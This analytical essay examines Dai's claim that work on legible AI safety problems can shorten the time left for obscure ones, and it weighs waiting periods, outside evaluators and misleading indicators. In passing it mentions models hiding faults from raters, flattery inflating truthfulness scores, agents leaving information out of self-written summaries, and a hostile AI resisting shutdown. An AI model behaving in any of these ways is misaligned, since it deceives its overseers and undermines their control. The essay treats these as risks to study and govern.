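Dai assumes that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while a safety problem they understand remains unsolved. If researchers solve that problem, deployment comes sooner. That leaves less time to solve the problems that leaders don't understand and therefore won't wait for. Dai thinks work on well-understood safety problems resembles work on making AI more capable in this respect.

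Suppose there is one legible problem and one obscure one. Researchers will solve the obscure problem at some point in the next ten years, with every date equally likely, and leaders will deploy as soon as researchers solve the legible one. If that happens in year t, the chance that the obscure problem is still open is

1 − t/10.

If the AI is deployed in year 6, the chance is 40%. If extra work solves the legible problem a year earlier, the chance rises to 50%. The extra work doesn't make the AI safer in other ways, because leaders would have waited for the legible solution anyway.

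If somebody explains the obscure problem so well that leaders wait for that solution too, the chance of deploying with the problem unsolved falls to zero, just as if researchers had already solved it. However, deployment may be delayed. If researchers solve the legible problem in year 5, there is an even chance that they have also solved the obscure one. Otherwise, leaders wait another two and a half years on average, so the average delay is 1.25 years. This is why Dai considers making an obscure problem highly legible almost as good as solving it.

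Parts of the argument are older. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warned that attempts to make AI safer can hasten its dangers, for instance when safety research also makes models more capable. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on understanding and controlling what happens inside a model, came closer to Dai's point. It acknowledged in an appendix that the work might make people less concerned about deceptive AI, and so encourage companies or countries to race harder. Dai extended this reasoning to every problem that leaders understand.

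### Do companies wait for known problems?

Several commenters on Dai's essay doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

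If companies deploy in year 5.5 regardless of which problems remain unsolved, the obscure problem has a 45% chance of still being unsolved at deployment, whether researchers solve the legible one in year 5 or year 6. In this version, the extra work to solve the legible problem by year 5 only helps, because it removes that problem before deployment without making the obscure one more likely to remain.

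Leaders might do either. Let q be the chance that they wait, and suppose that deploying with the obscure problem open does k times as much harm as deploying with the legible one open. If the harms simply add up, the extra work does more harm than good when

0.1 × k × q > 1 − q.

If the two problems are equally harmful, Dai's conclusion holds only if leaders are more than 91% likely to wait. If the obscure problem is ten times as harmful, 50% is enough, and if it is 100 times as harmful, about 9% is enough. People who expect an obscure problem to destroy humanity can therefore accept Dai's conclusion even if they think companies seldom wait.

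The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. But in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). As Dai would expect, Anthropic was waiting for progress on problems it understood, but it planned to wait for weeks, not until somebody solves alignment.

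Dai answered the sceptics by narrowing the claim to problems that are likely to delay deployment, such as a model that openly wants to exterminate humanity or one that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. The narrower claim is more convincing but covers fewer problems. After reading the essay, one commenter decided to care slightly less about protecting against AI-assisted biological and similar weapons. That would be a bad conclusion for a government to draw, because an attack could kill a great many people, and a company willing to publish its model's weights may not wait for safeguards.

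Most of the thirteen hazards wouldn't delay the release of a powerful new model. Companies might hold one back because it could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or because it misbehaved in tests, but they are very unlikely to wait until banks can detect cloned voices. A regulator can therefore act against deepfake fraud or driverless-car crashes without reducing the time available to work on hazards that are harder to see, though it will use up staff and money.

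Worrying about one AI risk doesn't seem to make the public worry less about others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who encountered stories about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about AI's current harms. The experiment can't show whether work on existential risk takes money, expertise or legislators' time away from those harms.

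### Could legible problems be steps towards obscure ones?

Paul Christiano worked on training AI with human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer. This addresses the fairly legible problem that a model may not do what its users want. A less legible problem is how people could supervise a system whose work they can't judge. In Dai's restatement, Christiano argues that the first problem must be solved before the second, because solving it builds the necessary knowledge and skills.

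In the ten-year example, the extra work does no harm if solving the legible problem a year earlier also brings the obscure solution forward by a year. The chance that the obscure problem is still open at deployment in year 5 is then 40%, the same as it was for deployment in year 6. If the obscure solution comes only six months earlier, the chance is 45%, so the work still does some harm.

Dai doubts that the connection is this strong. He also asks whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another commenter thinks that progress on legible problems often makes obscure ones worse, and gives human feedback as the main example. Training on human ratings could, for instance, teach a model to hide its faults from the raters.

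A third view in the discussion was that the best time to work on a danger may be just after it becomes legible, because researchers can then produce it in experiments and test solutions. The history of alignment tests gives this some support. When Bostrom described the treacherous turn in 2014, nobody could measure whether an AI knew it was being watched. By 2026, testers could count how often a model suspected it was being tested. They learned to do this by testing ordinary models for more mundane misbehaviour.

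Some kinds of work on visible risks help more than others with hidden ones. An agency that audits automated benefit decisions will learn how to check whether officials can still recognise a bad recommendation, which is useful against gradual disempowerment. An agency will learn much less about that risk from tracking down voice-cloning gangs.

### Are some problems obscure for a good reason?

Dai's essay gave no examples of obscure problems. He explained that most people would probably dismiss any example that seemed real to him but was illegible to them. Some readers found this unsatisfying, and one suspected that many such problems are neglected because they don't matter much. Dai soon published a list in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*.

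Many of the problems are philosophical, such as what makes something good and how a rational agent should make decisions. Dai thinks people will need AI systems that are competent at philosophy, both to rely on their help with safety research and to avoid catastrophic philosophical mistakes later. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, which introduces an interview with him, raises the possibility that AI systems' wisdom will lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

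Other problems on the list come from how people might behave with powerful AI. Someone who gained enormous power through AI might become corrupt or turn out to have had bad values all along. AI could manipulate people even if nobody intended it to. Dai also fears that much of human morality is an accidental product of competition for status, so an AI that faithfully carried out people's moral beliefs could do frightening things.

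Some items on the list are about strategy and overlap with the structural risks. Dai expects AI systems to coordinate so well that larger organisations gain a growing advantage, which would concentrate power. He also thinks it is difficult to win an AI race under strict safety limits. A regulator could act on both of these problems but could do little about the foundations of ethics. One commenter suggested leaving most of the philosophical problems until after people have built a very capable AI, provided they can still correct it. That would leave open who decides on the corrections and whether that person's values are good enough.

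A problem's obscurity is evidence that it isn't serious only to the extent that people have tried to explain it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an obscure problem is serious. If it is serious, each year of effort has a 20% chance of producing a convincing account of how it would cause harm. If it isn't, no such account will appear. After five years of failed attempts, the chance that the problem is serious falls to about 25%, whereas it stays at 50% if nobody has tried. It therefore seems reasonable to spend some money investigating neglected problems and to stop funding the ones that remain vague after years of work.

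*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and argues that governments should put observable harms first, because speculative ones divert money and attention. It counts bias, job losses and the concentration of computing power as observable. But these harms aren't especially legible to a regulator. Job displacement and errors in automated decisions each score only 7 out of 12, and US federal documents contain almost no concrete measures against concentrated power. Someone who rejects every AI takeover scenario could still want governments to work much harder on risks that are hard to see.

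### What would make the risks easier to see?

Each of the following measures would help with some criteria, but none of them would create a culprit for a structural risk.

| Measure | Main improvement | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Visibility, measurability | Incidents that the company hasn't noticed |
| Access for outside evaluators | Visibility, warning time | Harm that builds up outside the company |
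| Public indicators | Measurability, warning time | Changes that don't affect the indicator |
| Scenario exercises | Warning time, through a faster response | Hazards that nobody has imagined |
| Protected budgets for prevention | Warning time, by keeping people on slow hazards | Anything those people don't investigate |

Several jurisdictions already require reports of serious incidents, but a report is useful only if somebody can interpret it. *The Khipu Problem* (2026) is named after the knotted cords on which the Incas kept records, many of which nobody can read today. It warns that institutions could keep complete records of what AI systems did and still lose the ability to understand them.

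*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes a similar distinction for AI agents. An agent is auditable if people can reconstruct what it did, and legible if they can understand how it decided to do it. The document recommends that developers combine a summary of the agent's plan with a record of the tools it used, so that a reviewer gets a coherent account of each stage. This could also improve attributability, because an investigator could more easily tell a user's bad instruction from a fault in the model. But if the agent writes the summary, it could leave out information the investigator needs.

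Outside evaluators can look for things that a company has missed or would prefer to leave out. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

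Dario Amodei's plan was to give outside evaluators desks, entry cards and company computers, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's internal risk team. According to 机器之心's *AI真的跑太快？* (2026), the evaluators could publish important findings about risk without Anthropic editing them. In November he included this kind of access in his proposals for legislation (Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

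Evaluators like these might have found Anthropic's fourth break-in well before seven months had passed. They could also see whether a company was cutting its testing short to keep up with a rival, which would make the race between developers easier to observe. But they couldn't tell from Anthropic's offices whether a ministry that uses Claude was losing the staff who could work without it.

Scenario exercises can shorten both the delay in accepting a warning and the delay in acting on it. Officials can agree beforehand on which sign would convince them and draft an emergency order before they need it. Exercises are less useful for a hazard whose early signs nobody can describe.

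A protected budget keeps people working on slow hazards when a crisis would otherwise draw them away, but it doesn't directly reveal unknown ones. Some of the money should pay for looking where nobody has reported a problem, or the protected staff may just study the familiar hazards in more detail.

### When does an indicator make things worse?

A poor indicator can hide what it is meant to measure. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that scores on some safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as robustness, rise because models become more capable. A developer could then present gains in capability as progress in safety.

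On a hypothetical truthfulness test with 100 questions, one model gets 40 wrong, 30 because it doesn't know the answer and 10 because it tells users what they want to hear. Its successor gets only five wrong through ignorance but 15 through flattery. The score rises from 60 to 80 even though flattery causes 50% more errors. A regulator who saw only the score could conclude that flattery had declined, while one with no test would at least know that the question was open.

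If Dai is right that leaders wait for problems they understand, a misleading score is especially dangerous, because they would take it as a sign that they can stop waiting. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), developers pause some of their work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and resume once they meet certain safety thresholds. That could work well for dangers the tests measure accurately, but a danger nobody tests for would never cause a pause.

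*Safetywashing* recommends that developers claim a safety improvement only if it exceeds what greater capability would produce anyway. In the truthfulness example, a separate score for flattery would have been enough. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) suggests an earlier check, writing down how a harm arises and what evidence would distinguish rival explanations, so that governments don't target something that merely accompanies the cause.

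Even a good test of a model's individual answers can miss a gradual change in the people who use them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that some of the most dangerous systems appear competent while they weaken people's scepticism and make it unclear who is responsible. To detect these effects, a regulator would have to test the staff who use the model as well as the model itself.

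Visible harm can also lead regulators to the wrong company. People usually encounter harm in a finished product, such as a medical chatbot, so regulators may naturally focus on the firm that adapted a general model to make it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that weak rules that apply only to these firms can reduce safety.

Suppose the developer of a general AI model does six units of safety work and the firm that adapts it adds two. A new law then requires the firm's product to have a total of seven. The developer might cut its work to three and leave the firm to add four, so total safety would fall from eight to seven even though both companies obey the law. In the study's model, suitable standards for both companies avoid this and can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

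### What can be done about a hazard that stays hidden?

Dai isn't very hopeful that anyone can explain all the problems on his list to decision-makers. He and another commenter, Will Petillo, discussed instead convincing them that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see. Decisions about powerful AI would then depend on more than whether the known problems look solved. This is sensible advice but hard to turn into a rule, since somebody could use it to postpone any decision forever.

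A fixed waiting period is more practical because nobody has to identify the problem first. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

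In the ten-year example, delaying deployment from year 5.5 by 126 days would reduce the chance that the obscure problem was still unsolved from 45% to about 41.5%, and a 37-day delay would reduce it to 44%. These gains are small, and they depend on people continuing to work on the problem during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement.

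A longer pause could still end too early. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could be possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Dai worries that if the arguments for holding back are based mainly on misalignment, a breakthrough in alignment would seem to remove the reason for doing so, even if other serious problems remained. A government that agreed to a pause could guard against this by setting a minimum length and paying independent researchers to look for new problems before the pause ended.

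Governments can also make mistakes easier to reverse without knowing what the mistakes will be. A ministry that can still process pensions by hand could recover from many kinds of AI failure. Such backups would help much less against an AI takeover, because a hostile system might be able to stop people from switching it off.
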